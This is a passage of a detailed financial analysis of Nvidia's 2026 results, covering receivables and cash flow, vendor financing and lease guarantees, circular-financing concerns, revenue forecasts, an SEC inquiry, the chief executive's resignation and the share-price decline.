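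If customers had still paid in 45 days, receivables in July would have been about $48 billion. About $7 billion of the $22 billion increase therefore came from higher sales, and the other $15 billion came from slower payment.

The rise in days sales outstanding (DSO) looks smaller over a longer period. DSO was already 51 days at the end of January 2026, based on receivables of $38.5 billion and quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion, although Tomasz Tunguz, a technology investor, writes that it had stayed between 43 and 46 days for eight quarters. Receivables grew 55% in the July quarter. Tunguz compares 18% growth in revenue with 64% growth in receivables, but the 64% covers the six months since January. Measured from January, slower payment accounts for about $9 billion of July's receivables.

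DSO also depends on when in the quarter a company ships its goods. A large delivery in the last week raises it even if every customer pays on time.

Tunguz suggests watching DSO next quarter. If it holds steady or falls, that would suggest a single change in payment terms. Another rise would suggest that Nvidia is extending more credit to keep sales growing. On the October quarter's revenue of $115.8 billion, a DSO of 45 days would mean receivables of about $58 billion, and 60 days would mean about $76 billion. DSO is unlikely to return quickly to 45 days, because the orders with longer terms ship over several quarters.

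### Why cash flow fell in July

Operating cash flow is the cash a company receives from customers minus the cash it pays to suppliers, employees and tax authorities. It leaves out spending on equipment and on other companies' shares. Accountants usually calculate it by starting with net income and adjusting for everything that did not involve cash in the quarter. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Nvidia's results for the two quarters, with some related lines combined.

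| | April 2026 quarter | July 2026 quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | 58.3 | 59.7 | +1.4 |
| Gains on shareholdings and other non-cash items | −11.5 | −4.9 | +6.6 |
| Increase in receivables | −2.2 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Increase in inventory | −4.4 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Increase in prepayments and other assets | −1.0 | −5.5 | −4.5 |
| Increase in unpaid bills, taxes and other liabilities | +11.2 | +2.9 | −8.3 |
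| Operating cash flow | 50.3 | 24.1 | −26.3 |

Receivables account for about three-quarters of the fall. The last line before the total, which covers costs recorded but not yet paid, also contributed. Nvidia keeps the cash until it pays these costs, and it gained $11.2 billion this way in April but only $2.9 billion in July. Ehsan names higher tax payments as one cause of the smaller gain.

Longer payment terms therefore explain only part of the drop. If Nvidia had still collected payment in 45 days, operating cash flow would have been about $39 billion, well below April's $50.3 billion. The costs that Nvidia had recorded but not yet paid also raised April's figure.

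Half-year figures smooth out some of these swings. In the six months to July 2026, operating cash flow rose 74% from a year earlier to $74.4 billion, while revenue rose 96%. Nvidia generated $42 of operating cash for every $100 of revenue, down from $47 a year earlier. Some decline is normal in a company growing this fast, because it pays for parts and ships goods before it collects the money. Inventory continued to use up cash after July, rising by about $8 billion by the end of October.

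### Where the cash went

Nvidia needs little of its cash for factories because other companies make its chips. The table below shows its sources and uses of cash in the six months to July 2026, in billions of dollars, calculated from Nvidia's August release.

| Source | Amount | Use | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 74.4 | Share buybacks | 39.0 |
| New debt | 24.9 | Shares in other companies, minus sales | 35.2 |
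| Bonds and similar holdings sold, minus purchases | 4.8 | Dividends | 6.3 |
| | | Property, equipment and intangible assets | 4.5 |
| | | Other | 7.2 |
| | | Added to cash | 11.8 |

Nvidia spent $80.5 billion on buybacks, dividends and stakes in other companies, more than its operating cash flow. It borrowed $24.9 billion in the July quarter and ended the quarter with more cash than it started with.

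In September 2026, Nvidia's board approved another $150 billion of share buybacks. The company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter through buybacks and dividends, and had $227.3 billion of its buyback authorization left, according to its November release. The change in the authorization implies buybacks of about $22 billion in the quarter. Nvidia plans to use the rest by the end of fiscal 2028, according to the call transcript on 东方财富网. To do so, it would have to buy about $45 billion of shares in each of the five remaining quarters, roughly twice the October quarter's pace. Buybacks are not an expense, so they would not reduce net income, but on that scale they would compete for cash with customer credit, inventory and new investments.

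### How Nvidia supports its buyers

Vendor financing is money or credit that a seller provides to help customers buy its products. Longer payment terms are the simplest kind. Nvidia's other arrangements differ in how much of its own money it risks and when.

| Arrangement | Amount | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of shares in other companies | $42.4 billion in the six months to July 2026 | Already paid |
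| Further share purchases | $25 billion as of July 2026 | Promised, with conditions |
| Guarantees for land, power and buildings | $108.5 billion in August 2026, about $118 billion in November | Pays only if things go wrong |
| Cloud services that Nvidia will rent | $29 billion as of July 2026 | Pays as it uses them |
| Planned financing platforms | More than $500 billion over time | Outside investors' money |

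Nvidia's purchases of shares in other companies grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of fiscal 2026 to $42.4 billion in the same period a year later. It spent $26.6 billion in the April 2026 quarter, including $18.6 billion on unlisted companies, and $15.8 billion in the July quarter. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, lists another $25 billion of commitments to buy shares. Peddie reports that Kress said these target developers of AI models, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private companies, so the recipients are not all customers.

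Nvidia may not be able to sell these stakes when it needs cash. At the end of April, short-term lock-up agreements barred it from selling $27.4 billion of its listed investments, and longer ones covered $8.9 billion, in some cases until December 2027.

Under the cloud agreements, Nvidia pays its own customers for computing power, which Kress said it uses to design chips and develop its own AI models. A long contract from Nvidia can also make it easier for a cloud company to borrow money to buy GPUs. In separate deals with some AI clouds, Nvidia records the sale of the equipment at the start. Later, if the cloud company meets certain criteria, Nvidia also receives a share of what other companies pay to rent the equipment.

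#### The guarantees

A developer that builds a data center for a young AI company has to borrow against rent that the tenant may be unable to pay. Lenders therefore charge high interest rates or refuse to lend. If Nvidia promises to cover losses, lenders can rely on Nvidia's finances instead, and the developer can borrow at a lower rate. Nvidia pays nothing unless the tenant fails.

At the end of July, Nvidia's guarantees for AI cloud companies' leases came to at most $3.5 billion. In August it agreed to provide up to $105 billion of support for the campus in Ohio that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. SB Energy will lease 4.25 gigawatts of capacity to OpenAI for 20 years, and with limited exceptions the site may house only Nvidia's systems. Nvidia also has the option to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

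The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the contract as a residual value guaranty. The guarantor in such a contract generally promises to make up the difference if a property turns out to be worth less than an agreed minimum. Here the minimum includes the costs of the data centers, their power supply and the transmission lines. The liability cap is about $25 billion per gigawatt. Huang estimates that everything in a data center other than Nvidia's equipment costs about $20 billion per gigawatt, so the guarantee could cover nearly all of the site except the GPUs and related systems.

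The Ohio guarantees take effect as each data center becomes ready, beginning in fiscal 2029. Nvidia's exposure then falls as OpenAI pays its rent. By the November call, Nvidia's guarantees had risen to a total of $118 billion. Kress said the promises to neoclouds are conditional and that Nvidia would limit its support to land, power and buildings.

#### The financing platforms

On 10 August, Nvidia announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up independent platforms that would finance AI infrastructure. The target was to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. The partners still had to sign definitive agreements, so this money was not yet available to customers.

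The platforms could reduce Nvidia's role as a lender, because other investors would bear the losses. The size of the reduction depends on terms that the announcement did not include. If Nvidia had to guarantee the loans or take the first losses, it would keep much of the risk.

### The circular financing argument

Peddie wrote in August that Nvidia's deals raised "real circular-financing concerns" because the company was funding buyers of its chips. Ehsan considers both vendor financing and the ordinary strains of rapid growth as possible explanations for July's cash flow. Tunguz expects Nvidia to provide more financing as a larger share of its sales goes to companies with weaker finances than the hyperscalers.

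The full argument is that Nvidia gives a company money or makes it cheaper to borrow, and the company uses the money to buy more of Nvidia's products than it otherwise would have. If so, Nvidia paid for part of its own growth, and that part would disappear if the funding stopped.

Nvidia openly funds some of its customers. It owns shares in OpenAI, guarantees leases for AI clouds, and has agreed to provide financial backing for OpenAI's campus. If Nvidia returned cash to a customer, the payment would generally count as a discount under accounting rules and reduce revenue. When it buys a customer's shares at a fair price, it receives an asset, and revenue stays the same. The practice can therefore be legal and still make sales look more independent of Nvidia's funding than they are.

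Nvidia's investment is harder to trace once a company has received it, because it mixes with money from other shareholders, lenders and customers. A lab may spend it on salaries, or on computing power from a cloud company that uses Google's chips. Even when a lab rents Nvidia's GPUs, only part of the rent pays for the GPUs themselves. The link between Nvidia's support and its sales is much closer in the Ohio project, because the supported buildings will house almost nothing but Nvidia's equipment.

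The effect of Nvidia's funding on its revenue depends on whether customers would have bought less without it. Nvidia has been selling everything it can make. If OpenAI had ordered fewer GPUs in 2026, other customers would probably have bought the rest, and Nvidia's revenue would have been about the same. On this view, the funding affects which customers get the chips but not how many Nvidia sells.

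That reply is strong for a single customer but weaker for all of them together. Some companies in the queue for Nvidia's products can afford them partly because of Nvidia's support. Nvidia gives priority to customers whose data centers and funding are ready, and its guarantees help customers meet those conditions. If all the supported customers left the queue, the shortage might be much smaller.

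The growth is fragile only if the buyers also cannot earn enough from the equipment to keep buying without help. In November, Kress cited figures to argue that they can. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October. Growth in hyperscalers' cloud revenue had accelerated for six quarters in a row, and cloud companies' backlog of signed contracts had risen from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months.

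Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence of the three, because it comes from people and businesses that use AI. Kress estimated that the main frontier labs account for 15% of Data Center revenue, which would be roughly $60 billion in fiscal 2027 if Nvidia meets its forecast. Anthropic's sales alone were running above that. But labs also have to pay for staff, electricity and other companies' chips out of their revenue. The backlog is weaker evidence, because it includes contracts that some AI labs can honor only by raising more money from investors, possibly including Nvidia.

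### How much revenue could Nvidia have funded?

Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July 2026 was $177.8 billion. If all $42.4 billion it spent on shares had come back as orders in the same period, those orders would have made up 24% of revenue.

The effect on growth would have been larger. Revenue rose by $87.0 billion from the first half of fiscal 2026, and $42.4 billion is almost half of that increase. Without it, revenue would have grown 49% instead of 96%, which is still fast even under this extreme assumption.

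The true share is probably much lower. Some of the money went to companies that don't buy from Nvidia, and customers spent part of the rest on other things. Money invested in July is also very unlikely to have paid for racks delivered in May. As an illustration, if half of the money went to customers and two-thirds of that returned as orders, those orders would total about $14 billion, or 8% of revenue. Without them, revenue would have grown 80%.

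But $42.4 billion is not a strict upper limit, because an investment can help a company raise more money. If a neocloud receives $1 billion from Nvidia and uses it to borrow another $3 billion, it can spend up to $4 billion on GPUs. Investments from earlier years may also have supported orders in 2026, and the calculation excludes payment terms and guarantees.

Nvidia has not paid out the $118 billion it has guaranteed, and nearly all of it relates to buildings that will not open until fiscal 2029 or later, so it would be wrong to add it to the $42.4 billion. The Ohio guarantees can't have funded the sales in the October 2026 quarter, but they could increase revenue later, when OpenAI fills the campus with Nvidia's equipment.

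OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI computing had collapsed. The Ohio buildings would then be hard to rent to anyone else, and Nvidia would face claims under its guarantees while its own sales were falling. A payout of the full $118 billion would equal about half of Nvidia's shareholders' equity in July 2026, or one and a half quarters of operating income at the October rate.

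That is a maximum, not an expected loss. If OpenAI paid for several years before defaulting, Nvidia's exposure would already have fallen, and Nvidia would have sold at least one generation of equipment. Kress estimated sales of $150–200 billion for each generation. At a gross margin of about 72%, those sales would yield $108–144 billion in gross profit, about as much as the guarantee could cost. The worst case for Nvidia would be a default soon after the buildings opened, before OpenAI had installed much equipment.

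Huang defended the support on the August call, saying that many AI companies are not investment grade and lack the financial history to borrow cheaply, so Nvidia can help them obtain infrastructure. Outlook Business' *Nvidia’s Q2 FY27 revenue rose 106% year-on-year to $96.2 billion*, citing CNBC, reports that Huang also said other customers could use the same infrastructure for other work if necessary, and told the call, "I think the risk is low."

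While computing power is scarce, the ability to reuse data centers is good protection against the failure of one company. If a neocloud went bankrupt in late 2026, others would probably compete for its data centers. Reuse offers much less protection if many AI companies run short of money at the same time.

Huang describes the guarantees as help for companies too weak to borrow cheaply on their own, whereas Nvidia says the longer payment terms behind the July rise in receivables went to financially strong customers. The 60-day collection time is therefore poor evidence that weak buyers were struggling to pay, though it does show that Nvidia was lending more to its customers.

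### The telecom equipment boom

Nvidia's financing of its customers is usually compared with equipment makers' lending during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Lucent and Nortel, two large makers of network equipment, lent new telephone and internet companies the money to buy their products. They counted the sales as revenue when they delivered the equipment, but repayment depended on the borrowers' future success. Around 2000, investors stopped funding many of these companies. Winstar, a wireless network company that had borrowed heavily from Lucent, went bankrupt in April 2001. Equipment makers simultaneously lost the orders and much of the money they had lent.

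Nvidia runs a similar risk because it funds the customers its sales depend on. Its promise to support only land, power and buildings is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a customer that no longer has to find money for a building can spend more of its own money on GPUs.

The two cases also differ in important ways. Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than they could use, while Kress says Nvidia's cloud customers have no idle GPUs. Nvidia's largest customers are profitable and can pay for much of their equipment from their own earnings. Nvidia's products also cost it only about a quarter of their price, so if a customer fails to pay a $100 bill, Nvidia loses about $25 in cash already spent, although its accounting loss is the full $100.

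A network or data center can be full while investors subsidize its users and much emptier once those users have to pay the full cost, so high usage in 2026 doesn't show that demand will last. The comparison would become more worrying if customers kept taking longer to pay Nvidia, GPU rental prices fell, or Nvidia began financing the GPUs themselves on a large scale.

### The SEC inquiry

Several news organizations reported in November 2026 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating Nvidia. On 20 November, Reuters reported that the inquiry concerned accounting practices, citing two people briefed on the matter, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026). The New York Times reported the next day that the inquiry was at an early stage, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid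 deepening turmoil*. The Wall Street Journal could not establish exactly what the SEC was investigating, and the inquiry may end without charges.

Questions about Nvidia's disclosures had already grown because of its business with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities have investigated over suspected shipments of restricted AI chips to China. In 2025, Nvidia began reporting sales by the country where customers have their headquarters instead of by their billing addresses, and Singapore no longer appears in the breakdown. Hürriyet Daily News says it is unclear whether the inquiry is related to this change or to Huang's resignation.

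The new method assigns some sales to different countries but does not change the total, so it would not affect the 103% growth rate. None of these reports links the inquiry to Nvidia's investments in its customers or its guarantees.

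## Forecasts, orders and commitments

Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the January 2027 quarter and growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, which would bring that year's revenue to roughly $740 billion. The case for these forecasts draws on three very large sums that are not revenue: customers' orders, cloud companies' backlog of signed contracts, and Nvidia's own commitments to buy parts.

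### Who owes what to whom

Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own results. It creates no debt between the company and its investors. Investors generally can't win damages over a forecast that turns out wrong, provided the company made it honestly and attached proper warnings.

An order commits a customer to buy goods and Nvidia to supply them. Nvidia earns no revenue from the order until delivery. The customer may be able to delay or cancel, depending on the contract.

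Cloud backlog is the value of services that cloud companies have sold under contract but not yet provided. Customers owe this money to the cloud companies, and Nvidia isn't a party to the contracts. Kress put the industry's backlog at $2.5 trillion on the November call, according to the transcript on Eastmoney (东方财富网).

Supply commitments are Nvidia's promises to pay the companies that make its chips, memory and other parts. They rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October.

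| | Who has promised to pay | Whom | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Nobody | Nobody | $130 billion for the January 2027 quarter |
| Orders | Nvidia's customers | Nvidia | 2 million GPUs for AWS alone |
| Cloud backlog | Cloud companies' customers | Cloud companies | $2.5 trillion |
| Supply commitments | Nvidia | Its suppliers | $390 billion |

Suppose an AI lab signs a five-year, $10 billion contract with a cloud company. The cloud company's backlog rises by the full amount that day. It then orders $4 billion of Nvidia racks, and Nvidia orders about $1 billion of parts to build them. Nvidia records the $4 billion as revenue only when it delivers the racks. Adding up the backlog, the order and the parts would count the same demand three times.

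The timing also differs, because the cloud company earns its $10 billion at about $2 billion a year but needs most of the racks at the start. Nvidia's sales therefore depend more on how fast the backlog grows than on how large it is. If labs signed no new contracts for a year, cloud companies would still earn revenue from the old ones, but their orders for new racks could fall sharply.

Only part of the $2.5 trillion will reach Nvidia. Cloud companies run some of these services on their own chips, and their contracts also cover storage and software. The total may also count some computing power twice, because a hyperscaler that sells capacity to a lab sometimes rents that capacity from a neocloud, and the backlog would then include both contracts.

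#### How large the supply commitments are

Nvidia's supply commitments grew 40% in three months, twice as fast as its revenue. Much of the total is for memory. Tom's Hardware reports that the $160 billion of memory commitments in the July quarter included a supply pact with SK hynix.

The goods Nvidia sold in the October 2026 quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would last more than three years. If Nvidia meets its fiscal 2028 forecast of $740 billion in revenue at the gross margin it expects, the goods it sells that year would cost about $204 billion, and $390 billion would last less than two years.

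The commitments are good evidence that Nvidia believes its forecast, since it would lose a lot of money by being wrong, but weaker evidence that customers will buy. Nvidia had also ordered parts for the H20, and lost $4.5 billion when the US government restricted its export. A loss of 10% on the current commitments would be $39 billion, or half of the October quarter's operating income. Nvidia could probably delay some deliveries, and could resell some memory if it was still scarce, but reselling it would be much harder in a general AI downturn.

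### The January 2027 forecast

Nvidia expects revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, in the January 2027 quarter. The forecast excludes sales of data center processors to China. Its midpoint is 12% above revenue in the October 2026 quarter and 91% above revenue in the January 2026 quarter.

Because of the extra week, the simplest way to compare this quarter with others is to take thirteen-fourteenths of the forecast:

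130.0 × 13 ÷ 14 = 120.7

| | Forecast for 14 weeks ($ billion) | Growth from October 2026 | Scaled to 13 weeks ($ billion) | Growth from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 126.1 | +9% | 117.1 | +1% |
| Midpoint | 130.0 | +12% | 120.7 | +4% |
| High end | 133.9 | +16% | 124.3 | +7% |

Year-on-year growth at the midpoint falls from 91% to 77% on the same basis.

In August, Nvidia forecast $108 billion for the October quarter, 12.2% more than its July-quarter revenue. Its November forecast of $130 billion is also 12.2% above the latest quarter, but covers 14 weeks instead of 13. Wheatley notes that $130 billion would mean slower sequential growth, and the slowdown is larger after adjusting for the extra week.

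#### What the extra week is worth

Scaling by weeks assumes that Nvidia ships the same amount every week, which is unlikely. The extra week comes at the end of January. If Nvidia is still increasing its output of Vera Rubin then, that week could bring in more revenue than average, which would put underlying growth below 4%.

The extra week could bring in less revenue than a normal week, because Nvidia can sell only what its suppliers can deliver and its customers have room to install. If a supplier has promised a fixed amount of memory by the end of January, an extra week on Nvidia's calendar doesn't increase that amount. Underlying growth would be about 8% if the extra week were worth half a normal week, and the full 12% if it were worth nothing. But factories keep working during that week, so the true figure is probably nearer to 4% than to 12%.

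Nvidia said in its announcement, as reprinted by TechPowerUp, that the outlook "includes an additional week", but gave no amount for it. On the call, the company cited the extra week and costs linked to the change of leadership as reasons for higher operating expenses. An extra week at the October rate would raise operating expenses from $9.2 billion to $9.9 billion, but Nvidia expects about $11 billion.

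The extra week will also make sequential growth in the April 2027 quarter look weaker than it is, because that quarter will have 13 weeks again.

### How accurate past forecasts were

The table below compares some of Nvidia's forecasts, taken from its results releases, with the revenue it later reported. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Forecast | Revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
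| July 2022 | 8.1 | 6.7 | −17% |
| July 2023 | 11.0 | 13.5 | +23% |
| April 2025 | 43.0 | 44.1 | +2% |
| October 2025 | 54.0 | 57.0 | +6% |
| January 2026 | 65.0 | 68.1 | +5% |
| October 2026 | 108.0 | 115.8 | +7% |

During the AI boom, Nvidia's revenue has tended to exceed its forecasts, often by more than the stated margin of plus or minus 3%, so that margin is a poor guide to the likely error. A company that can sell everything it makes mainly has to predict its own output, and it has good reason to forecast cautiously because investors punish a miss more than they reward a slightly higher forecast.

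Nvidia narrowly beat its forecast for the April 2025 quarter, even though a new export rule, introduced after the forecast, stopped it from shipping about $2.5 billion of H20 chips. Without the rule, the surplus would have been larger.

Nvidia's forecasts have been cautious when supply limited its sales, but they can be too high when demand falls. Demand for gaming chips collapsed within a few months in 2022, and revenue for the quarter ending in July was 17% below what Nvidia had forecast in May.

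If Nvidia beat the January forecast by 7% again, revenue would be about $139 billion. Reported year-on-year growth would accelerate from 103% to 105%, but on a 13-week basis it would slow to about 90%.

#### Analysts' expectations

The consensus, which is the average of the forecasts published by analysts at banks and research firms, was $109.1 billion for the October quarter. That was only 1% above Nvidia's own forecast, so revenue beat both by a similar amount. For the July quarter, analysts expected $92.2 billion and Nvidia reported $96.2 billion, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026).

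Nvidia usually beats the consensus, so many investors privately expect more. Traders call this private expectation the whisper number. Gerut reports that before the August results, investment funds were hoping Nvidia would forecast $105–108 billion for the October quarter. Its forecast of $108 billion was at the top of that range, so it was less of a surprise than it would seem from published forecasts.

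Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter was $4.9 billion above analysts' average estimate of $125.1 billion. The quarter has an extra week, which is worth about $9 billion in sales. If roughly half of the analysts had left it out, that alone would explain the gap. Most of them may well have included the week, since it was predictable from Nvidia's calendar, but the average doesn't show how many did.

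### The fiscal 2028 forecast

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast a whole year ahead for the first time, saying it expected revenue to grow 70% in fiscal 2028. Analysts had been expecting growth of 44%, to about $570 billion. In November, Kress raised the forecast to about 75%. Nvidia has no earlier forecasts of this kind against which to judge its accuracy.

A growth rate needs a base, and the base is not final either. Nvidia earned $293.7 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. With $130 billion for the last quarter, in billions of dollars:

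293.7 + 130.0 = 423.7

423.7 × 1.75 = 741

"About 75%" could also mean 73% or 77%, which would give $733 billion or $750 billion, so $740 billion is precise enough.

The growth forecast rose by five percentage points from August. Gerut calculated that the original forecast implied revenue of $690–700 billion, and the new one implies around $45 billion more. A little over half of that increase comes from the larger base, since fiscal 2027 was better than expected, and the rest comes from the higher growth rate.

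Fiscal 2027 revenue would be 96% higher than the $215.9 billion of fiscal 2026, so growth of 75% in fiscal 2028 would be a clear slowdown. The slowdown is slightly exaggerated because fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks and the years on either side have 52. Average weekly revenue would grow 93% in fiscal 2027 and 78% in fiscal 2028. Nvidia would still add more revenue in dollars, about $318 billion in fiscal 2028 compared with $208 billion the year before.

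The annual and quarterly forecasts are hard to reconcile. If revenue grows by only 4% in the January 2027 quarter, on a 13-week basis, it would then have to grow by about 18% in each of the next four quarters to reach $741 billion. Revenue in the January 2028 quarter would be about $233 billion, twice the October 2026 figure. Nvidia may expect much more supply to arrive during 2027, and the price rises planned for February will add to revenue. But the forecast for the January 2027 quarter may be too low. If revenue in that quarter were $139 billion, growth of about 15% a quarter would be enough to reach the same total.

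### What the growth depends on

Kress said the forecast accounts for how ready customers' data centers are, how strong and lasting demand is, and whether customers can raise the money. For revenue to reach $740 billion, hyperscalers must spend more, AI companies must earn enough to justify that spending, the data centers must be built and powered, and Nvidia must get the parts.

#### Hyperscalers' capital spending

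According to Kress's figures, the five largest hyperscalers will raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Capital spending covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers.

That increase alone would not be enough for Nvidia to meet its forecast. If hyperscalers account for the same share of revenue in the January quarter as in the October quarter, Nvidia's sales to them will total about $219 billion in fiscal 2027, equal to 27% of the $800 billion. At 27% of $1.3 trillion, those sales would rise to about $355 billion. To meet the forecast, all other customers would have to buy $385 billion, 88% more than in fiscal 2027. This is possible, since Huang said in August that sales outside the hyperscalers were growing 100% a year, but even a small shortfall in purchases by neoclouds and labs, whose finances are weaker, could cause Nvidia to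 miss the forecast. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's Hyperscale category includes more than five companies and its fiscal year isn't the calendar year.

The best reason for doubt is that spending plans are not binding. Meta's capital spending fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, after its share price collapsed and shareholders objected to its costs. A hyperscaler could cut its spending plans for late 2027 long before Nvidia finished paying for the parts it has ordered. Some of the planned increase in spending will also cover higher memory prices rather than additional computing capacity.

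#### AI companies' revenue

Hyperscalers and neoclouds will keep buying only if the companies that rent their computers can pay. Nvidia expects AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to drive demand. Kress estimates that agents already account for about 80% of tokens. Huang said an agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing as a human user, depending on the task.

Anthropic's annual rate of $81 billion is what the company would earn in a year if sales stayed at the level of a recent month or quarter. It is small next to the investment it has to support. If cloud companies wrote off their $1.3 trillion of 2027 capital spending over six years, they would need about $217 billion a year to recover it, before electricity, staff and profit. The equipment has uses other than AI, and many other companies pay for AI, but revenue would still have to grow several times over.

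Token counts can make this growth look closer than it is. Kress said weekly token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had grown 3.5-fold in three months. If the price of those tokens fell by nearly 60% over the same period, as token prices in general have since May, spending on them rose by only 40%. OpenRouter's users are also unlikely to be typical, because they can easily switch to the cheapest model.

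#### Power and buildings

Racks need a building, cooling and electricity, which can take years to arrange. Nvidia has tried to shorten the wait with DSX POD, a design for data centers that partners assemble and test in containers before delivery. It also announced work with Australian companies on a planned build-out of up to 2 gigawatts by 2027.

How much power the forecast requires depends on which products Nvidia sells. If data centers provide 93% of fiscal 2028 revenue, data center sales will be about $690 billion. That equipment would need nearly 28 gigawatts at $25 billion per gigawatt, Kress's figure for Blackwell, but about 17 at $40 billion, her figure for Vera Rubin. The equipment sold in the October quarter would need roughly 4 gigawatts, or 16 a year at that rate. If Nvidia sold only Vera Rubin systems, it could therefore come close to its forecast with hardly any increase in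 the power its customers connect each year.

The move won't be complete, and few customers will buy the full range that the $40 billion assumes. Nvidia's sales are also an imperfect measure of whether power is available. Nvidia usually records revenue on delivery, so sales could grow faster than buildings are completed for several quarters while equipment sat in storage. Kress's statement that cloud customers are using all their Nvidia capacity doesn't rule this out, because racks they haven't installed don't yet count as capacity.

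Politics could also slow construction. The Democrats did well in the November 2026 midterms, and 东方财富网 reports worries that new US policies could hold back demand for computing. Kress replied that demand from AI agents would continue through 2027 and into 2028.

#### Parts

EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026) reports that Nvidia treats supply as the main limit on its growth through at least fiscal 2028. Huang said in August that demand was growing much faster than 70%, but supply allowed Nvidia to promise only 70% revenue growth. Nvidia later raised the figure to 75% because demand rose and suppliers provided more help. It has made $390 billion of commitments to secure parts.

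One missing part can still delay an otherwise finished rack, and money can't quickly replace a damaged factory or a supplier that falls behind. But the more serious objection is that a shortage can inflate orders. Customers who expect to receive less than they order have a reason to order more than they need, or to order from several suppliers. Demand then looks strongest just before supply catches up, and the surplus orders disappear once it does. Nvidia reduces this risk by favoring customers that have funding and a building ready, but even those customers may overestimate how much computing they will be able to rent out.

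The supply of parts and buildings will probably matter most in fiscal 2028, since Nvidia says it has more demand than it can meet. The later years of its supply contracts depend much more on AI companies' revenue, which is harder to forecast than memory deliveries.

### The change of chief executive

EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) notes that Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November, although its filing with the US securities regulator dates his departure to 11 November. Harvey Jones, who chairs the board, attributed the resignation to "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". Huang later said he was willing to return. Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him and had hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to look for a successor inside and outside the company.

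The forecasts are the first figures Nvidia has published since its founder left. Wheatley writes that many investors had wondered whether the company would withdraw its fiscal 2028 forecast, but Kress raised it. Kerravala takes this as a sign that Nvidia can carry out its plans without him, but thinks it is still unclear who will set the company's direction.

That seems right, although an interim chief executive five days into the job had a strong reason to reassure people. The forecast is more credible because it rests on orders, supply contracts and designs that were in place before November. Nvidia has already planned its products through Feynman, the platform due in 2028, so poor decisions by a new chief executive might not affect revenue until after fiscal 2028.

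### The share price

Reports of how the shares moved seem to contradict each other, mostly because they use different starting points.

Nvidia's shares were down more than 7% on the morning of 12 November, according to *Nvidia Stock Plunges Over 7% as CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (Manfredi, 2026). *NVIDIA Rises 8.8% Despite Jensen Huang Resignation and Board Probe* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports a rise on the same day because it compares the 2:40 pm price of $164.34 with the opening price of $151.00, which leaves out the drop between the previous close and the opening. The shares fell from one close to the next, which is the usual measure.

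The shares rose in late trading after the results but closed lower the next day. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) reports that they closed lower in seven consecutive sessions up to 20 November, losing 14% on that day and nearly 23% over the week. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*, gives the same percentages and calls the week's loss of about $900 billion in market value the largest on record. MarketWatch puts the loss over all seven sessions at $1.16 trillion.

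By the close on 20 November, Nvidia was worth $3.03 trillion. Its shares were more than 47% below their highest close, in early October.

It is unclear how much of the decline was due to the results. Judging by the weekly figures, the shares had already fallen about 10% by Thursday, before Reuters reported the SEC inquiry on Friday afternoon. The decline began weeks before Huang resigned, when investors were already worried about whether demand for AI would last. InternetUA's *Акції Nvidia впали на 14%* (2026), which cites CNBC, also lists the midterm elections and competition from Google and AMD as causes.

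According to the same article, Nvidia's shares traded at about 8.4 times the annual profit that analysts forecast, compared with 29 times for AMD. At a market value of $3.03 trillion, that implies a forecast profit of roughly $360 billion. Nvidia's net income in the October quarter was equivalent to $261 billion a year, so investors were paying less than 12 times its current earnings. They usually pay so low a multiple only when they expect profits to fall or think the forecasts carry unusual risks.

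The credit rating agency Moody's kept Nvidia's rating at Aa1, the agency's second-highest grade, but lowered the outlook from positive to stable, EconoTimes reports. Seaport Research analyst Jay Goldberg told MarketWatch that he expected the share price to stabilize, but that nobody was in a hurry to buy before knowing who would run the company.
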